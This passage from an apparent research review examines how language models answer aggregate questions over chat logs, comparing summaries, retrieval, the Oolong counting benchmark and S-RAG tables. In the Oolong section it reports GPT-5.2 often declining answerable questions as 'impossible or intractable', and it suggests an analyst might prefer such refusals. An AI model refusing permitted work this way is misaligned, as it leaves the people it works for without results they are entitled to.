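| 500 | 0.20 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.90 |

With 200 conversations from ordinary retrieval, o4-mini missed 86% of the average support set and still scored 0.69 on NDCG@5. This is partly because random ordering already scores 0.44, so 0.69 is less than halfway from chance to a perfect score. NDCG@5 also gives credit for near misses.

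The averages may also obscure large differences between questions. A recall of 0.7 on one question in five and zero on the rest would average 0.14, and the score would then mix good answers with guesses.

Conversations from outside the support set can also help. If the search ignores "in Canada" and returns medical conversations from everywhere, the results still show which medical subjects are common in general, which is a fair guess at what is common in Canada. That guess would fail where Canada is unusual, and those are the questions an analyst cares most about.

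In the table, the model scored 0.79 with five conversations from the support set and 0.71 with 500 from ordinary retrieval, even though the 500 had twice the recall. The choice of conversations mattered more here than the number of relevant ones the model saw. We would expect this from the sampling formula if the five were roughly a random sample, but the paper doesn't say how the researchers chose them.

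More conversations helped in every column, with diminishing returns. For PROBE, going from 5 to 50 conversations added 0.09, and going from 50 to 500 added 0.03. Someone who only needs the order of the leading answers would lose little by stopping at 50.

### Reasoning and fine-tuning

Some models can reason by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, so in this task they can keep a tally. Qwen3 32B can run with or without this reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues tested it both ways on summaries. Reasoning raised NDCG@1 from 0.72 to 0.81 with the oracle context, from 0.64 to 0.68 with PROBE, and from 0.48 to 0.54 with ordinary retrieval.

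Even with reasoning off, the prompt required an explanation before the ranking, so the model could do some counting in both conditions. The gain from reasoning was largest when the model had all the relevant conversations, which fits the idea that counting helps more when there are more relevant conversations to count. But the gain was slightly smaller with PROBE than with ordinary retrieval, even though PROBE found far more of those conversations. With about 600 questions, some of this pattern may be noise.

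The researchers also tried answering the questions without search. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, training it further on the full collection, and then asked it the questions with no conversations in the prompt. It scored 0.27 after training on raw conversations and 0.30 after training on summaries. Both scores are close to chance and slightly below what o4-mini got by guessing.

That result isn't very surprising, because fine-tuning on conversations rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text in each one, which it can do without storing how many came from Canada in a given week. The test covered one small model with one set of training settings, and the paper gives no score for the same model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training helped at all. The result is weak evidence about other training methods, such as training on worked examples of aggregate questions.

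### What each answer costs

Using PROBE on raw conversations, o4-mini processed 298.69 million input tokens to answer 6,027 questions. That is about 50,000 tokens per question, enough for only 43 conversations of average length. The 0.71 in the first table therefore probably comes from a *k* of around 50, where PROBE's recall was 0.35, rather than a *k* of 500, where it was 0.58.

Zhang and colleagues call such costs prohibitive. That seems right for a dashboard that refreshes thousands of figures every night, but too strong for an analyst with a few questions a day. The whole collection is about 208 million tokens long, so after roughly 4,200 questions, PROBE has read as much text as a model that reads every conversation once. A company with that many questions might do better to label every conversation and count the labels in a database, provided it knows in advance which labels it will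 want.

### Newer models and newer searches

Zhang and colleagues presented these results in November 2025, using models released in early 2025. No one appears to have published WildChat-AQA results for newer models, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current models would count. The recall figures should be a better guide to current performance, because they depend much more on the filters and embeddings than on the model that writes the answer.

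Larger context windows raise *k*. A window of a million tokens, which Tamang and colleagues treat as available, holds about 875 conversations of average length. For a support set of 5,000, that raises the maximum recall from 4% to only about 17%.

Newer search methods often let the model run the search itself. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model searches raw chat logs by keyword, reads the results, takes notes and searches again. It can restrict a search to a range of dates, and it skips sessions that earlier searches returned. On six sets of questions about long conversation histories, it averaged 58.2% correct, compared with 53.2% for the best system that organises the history in advance.

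Those questions ask for particular facts, such as the latest version of something the user said, and the system's limits suit them. It makes at most four searches with five direct matches each, so it finds at most 20 matching exchanges plus their neighbours. With a support set of 5,000 conversations, those 20 matches would give a recall of at most 0.4%.

With higher limits, a system still has to determine when to stop searching. The system in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) keeps searching and checking until it finds nothing new. But *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* reports that an OpenAI system with repeated searches still did poorly on aggregate questions because the model couldn't detect when it had found everything.

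## Replacing each conversation with a short summary: what is gained and lost

On WildChat-AQA, Zhang and colleagues gave five models both the transcripts and summaries of them, and every model scored higher on the summaries, although these were only about a fiftieth as long. The main objection to replacing transcripts with summaries is that whoever writes a summary has to decide what to leave out before anyone has asked a question.

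### Why the models did better on summaries

Each cell below gives NDCG@1 on transcripts, as in the previous section, then on summaries. The oracle column again covers only about 600 questions.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | PROBE | Oracle context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.81 |
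| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.85 |

GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 0.03 in the oracle column could be mostly noise, but summaries scored higher than transcripts in all fifteen comparisons. Some gains are as large as the difference between models. Given the right conversations, Qwen3 32B scored 0.81 on summaries, slightly more than o4-mini scored on transcripts.

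One reason is that summaries let the model cover more conversations. With PROBE, o4-mini read the equivalent of about 43 average transcripts per question. With summaries it read only about 18,000 tokens, but that is enough to cover several hundred conversations, even with dates, usernames and the question itself included. PROBE also had its highest recall when it searched summaries, probably because the embedding of a transcript mixes together everything in it, including the chatbot's long replies, while the embedding of a summary mostly reflects what the user asked for.

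Saving space and changing the search results can't fully explain why summaries help, because the researchers also compared equal numbers of conversations taken directly from the support set. Gemma and the Qwen models still did substantially better on summaries. For GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, the gap was smaller with fewer conversations but widened notably at 100, which take up about 114,000 tokens as transcripts and 2,150 as summaries. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble aggregating information from longer, noisier texts.

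Summaries also leave the answering model less to do. To count topics from transcripts, it must first work out what each user wanted, whereas with summaries it mostly has to count. If a large model such as GPT-4o wrote the summaries, then a model much better at understanding transcripts did that first step for Gemma, which has only 4 billion parameters. This may explain some of Gemma's gain of 0.09 in the oracle column. It is a less convincing explanation for o4-mini, which is itself good at understanding transcripts.

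Summaries save tokens overall only if many questions are asked about the same collection. With PROBE, o4-mini read about 32,000 fewer tokens per question on summaries than on transcripts. But a model has to read the whole collection once to write the summaries, and it would take about 6,500 questions to save as many tokens as that uses, slightly more than the benchmark contains.

### Did the benchmark favour summaries?

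Zhang and colleagues don't say where the summaries in these tests came from. They were probably the ones GPT-4o wrote while the researchers were building the benchmark, which the researchers also used to work out the topics. GPT-4o's limit was 30 words, and the summaries in the tests average 21.5 tokens, or about 16 words. The benchmark's browsing tool also shows one generated summary beside each conversation. The later summaries that focus on a single topic would fit the length too, but a conversation could have up to three of those.

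If so, the test is partly circular. GPT-4o drafted the list of topics from batches of these summaries, so a subject missing from the summaries was unlikely to get on the list. GPT-4o also wrote the keywords in response to the same request as the summaries. That request included an instruction to focus on the user's query, so it is unsurprising that the benchmark has topics for what users asked about and none for how the chatbot behaved.

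The circularity is only partial, because the labels didn't come from the summaries alone. GPT-4o was told to assign topics based first on the user's messages in the transcript, then on the chatbot's replies, and to use the summary only if necessary. The final filter favored neither transcripts nor summaries, because it used the better of o4-mini's two scores on each question, one with transcripts and one with summaries. A question that o4-mini could answer only from the transcripts would therefore have passed.

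A bigger concern is that the labelling instructions favour the same content as the summaries. They told GPT-4o to choose as few topics as possible, based on the user's main demand, and to avoid topics that were only slightly involved. Suppose a user asks for a cheap bread recipe and mentions having just lost a job. GPT-4o would label this conversation as cooking, and the summary would probably mention only bread. A model that reads the transcript and also counts the conversation under money problems would lose marks, even though the transcript supports its answer. Some of the "noise" in the transcripts is therefore real content that the answer key leaves out.

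The results are good evidence that summaries help models rank what users mainly asked for. To find out whether summaries help with anything else, researchers would need questions about other properties, such as whether the chatbot refused a request, and labels from people who had read only the transcripts.

### What a summary can't settle

If two conversations have the same summary but only one meets a question's condition, a model that sees only the summaries must treat them alike and will get at least one wrong, however good it is. For example, "User asks for a cheap bread recipe" could describe both the user who lost a job and another who just likes cheap bread. A summary written before anyone has asked the question is therefore useful only for conditions that a reader can decide from its text. The same limit applies to systems that repeatedly summarise a full context window to make room.

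Li and colleagues call this kind of preprocessing "a bet placed before the question is known". They compared systems on questions about particular facts. RAPTOR, which builds a tree of summaries, averaged 27%, while a search of the original text, using the same embedding model as Zhang and colleagues, averaged 42%. The two systems differ in more than their use of summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the result is the opposite of the one on WildChat-AQA. A question about a particular fact often depends on a detail that there was no reason to include in a summary.

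Individual errors matter less for aggregate questions, because a total can be useful even when many of the decisions behind it are wrong. Suppose *n* conversations meet a condition and a fraction *r* of their summaries still show it. The count from the summaries is then about *r* × *n*, assuming no summary mentions the condition falsely. If *r* is known, dividing the count by it gives approximately *n*. Even if *r* is unknown, rankings and trends are correct when it is the same for everything being compared, but they can be badly wrong when it varies.

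Suppose that in each of two months, 80 of 1,000 conversations mention money worries in passing. The summaries keep the mention for half of these conversations in the first month and a quarter in the second. An analyst counting from the summaries would find 40 mentions and then 20, and would report that money worries had halved, although the true count was 80 in both months.

This could happen if the company switched to a different summarising model or lowered the word limit, or if conversations got longer and left less room in the summary for a passing remark. Collecting more data would make the false trend more convincing. With 100,000 conversations a month, the counts would be 4,000 and 2,000, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

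Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that when three smaller open models summarised life-story interviews, the themes shifted by different amounts for different groups of people. It concludes that the models are less suitable for comparing experiences across racial backgrounds. Many of the shifts were small, though, and some of the models may still be good enough in practice. The halving in the invented example is deliberately large.

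### Which questions lose the most

The most detailed measurements come from customer service. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarise 2,500 real calls to contact centres. GPT-4o then labelled every turn of each call and every statement in each summary on 15 dimensions, such as topic and sentiment. For most dimensions the researchers calculated coverage, the share of the labels found in a call that also appear in its summary. These are some of the averages over the 20 models:

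| What the labels describe | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Types of specific detail, such as a case number or product ID | 54% |
| Who repeated what | 62% |
| The agent's actions, such as questioning or empathising | 67% |
| Topics | 77% |
| Sentiment | 83% |
| Urgency | 93% |
| Who was speaking | 98% |

A label counts as covered if it appears in the summary at least once, so these figures overstate how much the summaries keep. For example, a summary that includes only one of five product IDs gets full credit for product IDs.

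Summaries most clearly lose **passing mentions**. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, which are closer to WildChat than phone calls are. The summaries were two to nine sentences long, and 73% left out some detail. The researchers call that standard extremely harsh, since a summary is meant to leave things out. A better indication is that 30% of the summaries left out at least one turn entirely, even though a bare mention was enough to count as including it and greetings were ignored. One-sentence summaries would presumably leave out more.

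Summaries can also lose details through vague wording. *SAUCE* (2026), which scores summaries of conversations, gives examples of summaries in which the speakers discuss "various" personal matters or family updates. Such a summary may be accurate, but nobody can use it to count illnesses or house moves. GPT-4o scored highest for faithfulness, while a DeepSeek model scored highest for coverage. A company that chooses a summariser only for making few false statements may therefore get one that leaves more out.

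The effect of summarising on **tone** is harder to predict. In the contact-centre study, every model gave negative sentiment more weight in the summaries than it had in the calls, so a count of unhappy customers based on these summaries could be too high. In the earlier example of the furious tenant, a summary that recorded only the request would make the count too low. An analyst who doesn't know how the summariser handles tone can't tell whether to adjust the count up or down.

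**The assistant's own behaviour** is often left out because summaries focus on the customer or user. The summaries of calls omitted a third of the types of action agents took and consistently underrepresented rapport-building. The instructions GPT-4o was given for summarising WildChat conversations would make this worse, since a summary focused on the user's query is unlikely to mention a refusal or wrong answer from the chatbot.

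Even when a summary mentions the assistant's behaviour, it may be wrong. In Ramnath and colleagues' data, 21% of summaries presented a speaker's statement as fact. In one example, the assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it began looking one up, although the summariser couldn't know whether it had. Counts based on such summaries would overstate how often an assistant did what it promised.

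**Later parts of a long conversation** are also at risk of being left out, although the evidence on which parts summaries miss is mixed. The models that summarised phone calls overrepresented the early part. Ramnath and colleagues found that summaries most often missed turns in the middle and tended to focus too much on the ending. Their conversations had at most 20 turns, so they provide little evidence about longer ones, such as when someone spends an afternoon on a coding problem and then asks about a divorce. WildChat-AQA has a similar limitation because it excludes most long conversations.

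**Links between conversations** are missing because the summariser sees only one conversation at a time. Two summaries might both read "User asks for help fixing a Python script". The metadata can show that both conversations came from the same person, but not whether that person returned with the same script because the first answer hadn't worked. Rewording also hides copied prompts. If a thousand people paste in the same prompt, the transcripts match almost word for word, but the summaries may differ slightly and look like independent requests.

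Shorter summaries lose more, though perhaps not much more. Across the 20 models in the contact-centre study, coverage tended to fall as compression rose (correlation −0.62). The model with the shortest summaries made them 41 times shorter than the calls and averaged 78% coverage. The model with the best coverage averaged 82%, with summaries 17 times shorter than the calls. WildChat-AQA's summaries are about 53 times shorter than the transcripts, which is outside the range of these models, so coverage could fall faster at that level of compression.

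### Missing information is hard to notice

Readers can check a false statement in a summary against the transcript, but, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Their method measures how much a summary depends on a chosen fact in the source. They tested it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with one summary in each pair covering the fact and the other omitting it. After they adjusted for harmless differences in wording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

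General quality ratings don't reliably measure how complete a summary is. In the contact-centre study, a model acting as judge gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5, although about a fifth of the labels were missing. The researchers then wrote a new prompt that made the summaries more complete, but the judge's scores went down.

A strong model can catch the larger gaps in a summary if it has the transcript. In Ramnath and colleagues' data, GPT-5 spotted turns that a summary had missed with 83% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The other three models they tried scored between 55% and 64%. A company could run a similar check on a random sample of conversations each month. If the omission rate changed, an apparent trend in the summaries might be false, though missed turns are only a rough guide to how often a particular kind of remark gets lost.

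### Summarising again with the question in view

The most direct remedy is to go back to the transcripts once the question is known. Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Memory Summarization in Utility Intent*, tested how much this could help. For 500 questions about long conversations, they had a small model summarise the passage that contained the answer, given either the passage alone or the passage with the question and correct answer. The model that then answered the questions scored nearly twice as high when it used the summaries written with the question and answer.

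This is an upper limit, since in practice nobody has the answer in advance. The questions were also about individual facts rather than totals. But both conditions used the same summariser and passage, so the difference must come from what the summariser knew about the summary's purpose.

For a count, the new summary can be as short as "yes" or "no". In the two-month example, a model would reread all 2,000 conversations and record whether each user mentioned money worries. Apart from label errors, it would find 80 such conversations in each month. At the average length of a WildChat-AQA conversation, the rereading would take about 2.3 million tokens. Rereading the benchmark's whole collection would take roughly as much reading as the original summaries did.

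A summary made for one question tends to drop details that other questions need, so the next question may require another pass over the conversations. Lei and colleagues call this loss "collateral erasure". *Chronos* (2026) describes the same trade-off in systems that give chatbots a memory. Most of these systems extract information when a conversation arrives. Extracting it again for a specific question gives more relevant results but adds computation each time. It also requires the company to have kept the transcripts, which it may not want to do for privacy reasons.

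Filtering by metadata first, or reading only a random sample, would leave fewer conversations to read. But if 8% of conversations mention money worries, a sample of 200 from each month gives each monthly estimate a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out a real fall from 8% to 4%.

Using the old summaries to decide which transcripts to reread is riskier. It works if the question is about the user's main request, which the summary probably mentions. It misses passing mentions, as counting from the summaries does, because the conversation about bread would never be selected for rereading.

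An analyst who knows roughly what people will ask can cover several questions in one pass. Anthropic's Clio similarly extracts several facets from each conversation. Lei and colleagues train a summariser on example questions and answers so that it learns which kinds of detail tend to matter. The summariser also writes a separate entry for each subject in a conversation, to limit collateral erasure. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system scored 35.6 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 30.1 for the best rival.

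Better instructions alone help a little. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues told nine models which kinds of information they tended to neglect, average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points, and most of the summaries got longer.

When Zhang and colleagues needed subtopics, they summarized the original transcripts again, once for each topic in a conversation. That is practical for a benchmark that is built once, but an analyst who gets a new question every day would have to decide each time whether the old summaries are good enough.

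## Oolong: can a model count when everything is in front of it?

On WildChat-AQA, even models that got the right conversations fell short of a perfect score, and it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from miscounting. The *OOLONG* benchmark (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing counting alone. The model gets the whole collection in its prompt, so it doesn't have to search, and in one half of the benchmark the texts are easy to label.

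Oolong-synth consists of short texts such as phone messages and film reviews, and Oolong-real consists of transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Neither half uses chatbot logs, but the task is the same as it would be with chatbot conversations, because the model has to pick out the items that meet a condition, classify each one, and add them up. For example, "Which user sent the most spam?" has the same form as "Which user asked most about housing?"

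### Short texts with users and dates

Oolong-synth reuses ten datasets of labelled texts, which the researchers chose because they could easily label the texts themselves. The datasets include text messages labelled as spam or not, news stories in four subject areas, positive and negative film reviews, and questions in ten categories from Yahoo's question-and-answer site. The test questions come from eight of the datasets.

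To build a prompt, the researchers pick a random mix of labels, draw texts to match it, and give each text a user ID and a date. The random mix stops a model from relying on general knowledge, such as the fact that most phone messages aren't spam. Prompt lengths double from about 1,000 tokens (1K) up to 4 million, with 400 test questions at each length. An entry in the spam dataset averages 57 tokens, so a 128K prompt has room for about 2,100 messages and an 8K prompt for about 130.

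One mislabelled text can spoil the answers to many questions. The researchers therefore discarded every text that two fairly modest models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, both got wrong. This removed at most 0.6% of any dataset. Some of the discarded texts were plainly mislabelled, such as an app review that reads "Kill Me" but was labelled "positive", while others were just hard to classify.

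Oolong-synth has three types of question. Counting questions are about which label is most or least common, or how many texts have a given label. User questions add a condition on the user ID, or are about which user has the most texts with some label. Timeline questions use the dates, for example to find whether spam was more common before or after a certain day, or in which month one label first outnumbered another. These questions cover totals and changes over time, which WildChat-AQA leaves out.

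### Partial credit for a wrong number

Answers that are labels, dates, users or comparisons must be exactly right. A number earns partial credit:

score = 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|

Here *y* is the correct count and *ŷ* is the model's answer. If 50 messages are spam, an answer of 51 scores 0.75 and an answer of 60 scores 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

The formula depends on the absolute size of the error, so scores on these questions would fall as prompts get longer even if a model's percentage error stayed the same. A model that tends to overcount by 1% would answer 1,010 for a 128K prompt with 1,000 spam messages and score 0.06, but it would usually get the right number for an 8K prompt with 50.

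An analyst can often accept errors that would lose nearly all the marks on Oolong. A random sample of 200 of the 2,100 messages would be enough to tell that roughly half of them are spam, but a count estimated from that sample would typically be off by around 50 and score almost nothing.

The timeline questions may be similarly strict. If the researchers drew the dates independently of the labels, as their description suggests, any difference in how common spam is before and after a given day is due to chance. A model would need nearly exact counts to tell when spam is more common. WildChat-AQA, by contrast, favours questions with lopsided answers.

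### Counting dice rolls

Oolong-real uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out characters and roll dice to decide whether their actions succeed. An episode lasts four or five hours, and its transcript averages 55K tokens. Fans from the CritRoleStats project counted the rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and Bertsch and colleagues used those counts as the correct answers. The questions include how many rolls a character made, which type of roll was most common, and which spell each character cast first. A prompt contains one to 24 episodes, up to 1.3 million tokens.

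The items to count are scattered through the talk. In one passage, the players call out numbers to settle who acts first, and one says 21 and then corrects it to 22. The passage contains many numbers but only seven rolls. In another, the person running the game lets a player take back a move and roll again, and the two rolls should count as one.

Numbers are scored as in Oolong-synth, and a list earns credit for the items it shares with the correct list, according to *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026). The fans' accuracy matters because a perfect model would lose a quarter of the marks on a question if they had missed one roll. Several fans cross-checked the counts, which Bertsch and colleagues trust more than the work of paid annotators with no interest in the show.

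The counts are public, so a model might have memorised them. To test this, the researchers asked three models 100 of the questions, giving them the episode numbers but no transcripts. The best run got six right.

### Scores at different lengths

These are scores out of 100 for some of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested.

| Model | Synth, 8K | Synth, 32K | Synth, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
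|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| o4-mini | 83.1 | 51.9 | 39.5 | 41.7 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Nearly all the models accept at least 200K tokens, so these prompts fit comfortably, but only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50 on Oolong-synth at 128K. Random guessing scores a little under 20 at 80K and 160K, according to a calculation in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026). Timeline questions were the hardest of the three types.

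A prompt full of conversation summaries resembles an Oolong-synth prompt, which has hundreds of short texts, each with a user and a date. Summarizing shortens the conversations but leaves just as many to count. On Oolong-synth, o4-mini scored 65.1 at 16K and 44.2 at 64K, which is consistent with its better results on summaries than on transcripts in WildChat-AQA. But a longer Oolong-synth prompt also contains more items, so the drop could come from the extra text or from the extra counting.

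There is some evidence that length alone lowers scores. Many models score about the same on both halves of Oolong at similar lengths, even though nearly every line of an Oolong-synth prompt matters and much of a *Critical Role* transcript is chatter. But recognising a dice roll in conversation is probably harder than recognising spam, which could offset the advantage of having fewer items to count.

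### Giving the models the labels

Bertsch and colleagues reran Oolong-synth on four models with the correct label printed beside each text. The models only had to find the relevant rows and count the labels, without having to judge whether a message was spam.

Giving models the labels raised scores by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gains did not consistently grow with prompt length, as they should have if mislabelling explained why models do worse on longer prompts, which contain more texts to mislabel. GPT-5-nano also gained no more than GPT-5, so weaker labelling doesn't explain the gap between them either. Most of the loss must come from finding the right rows and adding them up.

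The models in this test could not run code, so they had to keep track of hundreds or thousands of rows by reading and writing text. A few lines of ordinary code would count labelled rows without error.

For Oolong-real, the researchers gave the models background knowledge, such as the level of each spell or a description of each type of roll. GPT-5 gained 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.6. Bertsch and colleagues read this as the same result, but it is weaker evidence, because the models still had to recognise each unmarked roll in the transcript.

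The Oolong-synth result also depends on how easy the texts are to label. The researchers picked simple datasets and then removed the texts that models found hard, which left little labelling error. Topics in chatbot conversations are much less clear-cut, as the moderate agreement between WildChat-AQA's human labellers showed, so labelling errors could matter more there.

### No answer at all

Many of the lost points come from questions a model never answered. On Oolong-synth prompts of 256K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of questions and Gemini 3 Pro for 45%, because they reached their output limit while still reasoning. At 512K, this happened to Gemini 3 Pro on only 12% of questions, and the researchers don't know why.

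DeepSeek-R1 had the same problem at every length. It did better than o4-mini on Oolong-real but worse than chance on Oolong-synth. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, check 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. By Luna's count, 56% gave no answer, 76% broke off mid-sentence, and 27% discussed whether the task was impossible. DeepSeek-R1 seemed to label every text before deciding which ones the question was about. In one example it had 21 pairs of sentences to classify and ran out of tokens on the 20th, so its output limit may also have been low.

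On WildChat-AQA, reasoning helped Qwen3 32B in every condition. On Oolong-synth, the reasoning version of a smaller Qwen model scored zero at every length because it almost never finished, while the version without reasoning averaged 40.7. Reasoning seems to help as long as the model has room to write out the labels. Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano did better on short prompts with high reasoning effort than with low, but the advantage mostly disappeared beyond 64K. They suggest that a model might do better using a rougher method, such as double-checking less often, than running out of space.

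GPT-5.2 often declined to try, describing the task as impossible or intractable. At 256K, it attempted 32% of the Oolong-synth questions and got 52.8% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Overall, GPT-5 answered about 37% of all the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. The benchmark gives no credit for declining, but an analyst might prefer GPT-5.2's behaviour because a refusal can't put a wrong total in a report. However, the difference in accuracy on attempted questions is small, and GPT-5.2 may have attempted easier ones.

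GPT-5 scored lower when it searched the *Critical Role* transcripts than when it read them in full. The researchers gave it a keyword search over individual lines, a tool for running code, and up to five steps. Its score was 16 points lower with one transcript and 18 points lower with two. Most of these questions depend on dozens of separate details, and a player may announce a roll with nothing but a number, so a keyword search has little to match. A better search with more steps might narrow the gap.

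### Newer models

Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on freshly generated Oolong-synth questions, 30 at each length. On the same 100-point scale, it scored 72 at 10K, 60 at 40K and 48 at 320K. On RULER, an older benchmark in which most tasks involve finding facts planted in a long text, it scored between 93 and 95 at every length. The model therefore has much less trouble finding a few facts in a long prompt than adding up many.

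The newest model with a published Oolong score appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced in July as the company's flagship. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave it 50 Oolong-synth questions at 128K. It answered 64% correctly by reading the prompt directly, well above GPT-5's 46 and close to Gemini 3 Pro's 62. With only 50 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points, so it is unclear how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with Gemini 3 Pro.

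OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but its high retrieval scores are a poor guide to how well it would count. The software developer Simon Willison noted in September 2026 that it scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle retrieval test at 256K to 512K tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. GPT-5.2 was also very strong on OpenAI's retrieval tests, yet it did worse than GPT-5 on Oolong-synth.

Oolong-synth scores from different papers are hard to compare. *TrajLong* (2026) reports 78.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far above the 55.3 that Bertsch and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, normally the stronger model. The two papers probably used different prompt lengths or settings. The 78.2 is an average over three attempts. Taking the best of the three gives 91.0, so the model's answers to the same question must vary a good deal from one attempt to the next.

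### Couldn't a simple loop do this?

An obvious objection to Oolong-synth is that a model shouldn't have to count 2,100 messages in one go. A program could send it the messages one at a time, ask "Is this spam?" and add up the answers. This would remove most of the difficulty that Oolong-synth measures, because the model would not have to keep a tally.

Bertsch and colleagues accept that such a loop could work in theory, but reply that a loop could also pass many accepted tests by checking each sentence in turn for a planted fact. They also argue that Oolong-synth reflects how people use chatbots. Users upload a large file and ask a question about it, and few break the job into parts first. They also point to Oolong-real, because a *Critical Role* transcript is harder to split into independent pieces. A roll in one line may depend on a rule that the players argued about several minutes earlier.

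The reply defends the benchmark well as a test of models, but it gives a company no reason to avoid loops. Chatbot conversations are more like the messages in Oolong-synth than a *Critical Role* episode, because each one is already a separate record with a user and a date. A loop is the natural method for questions that depend on checking each conversation separately, such as how many users asked about rent. It works less well for questions about links between conversations.

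Giving a model tools has much the same effect as a loop. Pham and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four systems that let it work through the prompt in steps, and all four beat direct reading. The best was mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent that can open files and run commands. It got 86% right at $0.22 per question, compared with 64% at $0.69 for direct reading. A recursive language model, which writes and runs such loops itself, got 78% at $3.70. *LongHarness Bench* doesn't describe how mini-swe-agent handled these questions, but on another task in the paper, the agent put facts into a table and checked them with a script, which is cheaper than having the model reread the text.

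The same pattern appears with an older model, GPT-5. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports scores of 59.2 for reading the full text and 71.8 for a coding agent on 199 Oolong-synth questions of all lengths.

Splitting up the work introduces its own errors. Sandlund trained a small model to divide a long prompt among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and to combine their results. On prompts of 40K tokens or more, it roughly matched GPT-5.4 given the whole prompt. But its scores fell from 61 at 10K to 47 at 320K, partly because errors built up in labelling and in merging the partial counts.

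Ordinary code can do the merging exactly, so only the labels can be wrong. A model that mislabels 1% of 2,100 messages makes 21 errors. If each error is equally likely to raise or lower the count, the total will typically be off by about 4, which scores 0.32. If all the errors push the count in the same direction, it will be off by 21 and score close to zero.

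## Turning text into rows: S-RAG, AGGBench and semantic operators

A database can do the counting once it has a column for every label the question needs, as one did for WildChat-AQA's correct answers. Some systems fill in the columns before anyone asks a question, others wait for the question, and a few skip the table and search the text until they find nothing new.

A row filled in ahead of time is a kind of per-conversation summary. It makes counting easy, but like a 30-word summary, it leaves out whatever its designer didn't think to include.

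This section's running example is the question "When the chatbot refused a request from a user in Canada, what was the topic most often?" WildChat records the user's country, but the topic and the refusal have to come from the text of the conversation. WildChat-AQA has a column for the topic but none for refusals.

### Filling in the table first

S-RAG, the system in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, first creates a schema, a fixed list of fields to fill in for every document. GPT-4o reads 12 documents and 10 sample questions and revises the schema over four rounds. Each field has a name, a type, a description and some example values. For hotel pages, the fields might include the city and the guest rating.

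A model then reads every document and fills in a record, and code checks that each value has the right type. The records go into a single SQL table. The system also computes statistics for each column, such as the range of a numeric column or the distinct values of a text column. When a question arrives, a model uses these statistics to translate it into SQL, so the query can search for "USA" if the table uses that spelling. The database runs the query, and a model turns the result into a sentence.

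One test question is about the average number of goals per tournament in 22 Wikipedia pages on football World Cups. A system using vector retrieval (the embedding search described earlier) found figures for 13 tournaments and answered 133.8. A model given as many pages as would fit in its context window read eight and answered 119.25. S-RAG averaged all 22 and gave the correct answer, 123.64.

The researchers tested S-RAG on three collections. Hotels has 350 pages and 193 questions, World Cup has the 22 pages and 80-odd questions, and FinanceBench has 360 company filings and 50 questions that its makers class as aggregative. The researchers ran S-RAG once with the schema it had inferred and once with a schema they supplied, which had every field the questions needed. The figures are percentages of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

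| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | 33.1 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| Reading as much as fits | 47.3 | 44.1 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's file search | 18.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 51.8 | 76.9 | 23.4 |
| S-RAG, given schema | 89.9 | 85.6 | 72.5 |

S-RAG came first on every collection when it was given the schema. When it had to infer the schema itself, it lost 38 points on Hotels and fell far behind ordinary retrieval on FinanceBench. The inferred schemas lacked some fields and described others vaguely. For example, the description of capital expenditure gave no unit, so the table recorded both a million and a billion as 1.

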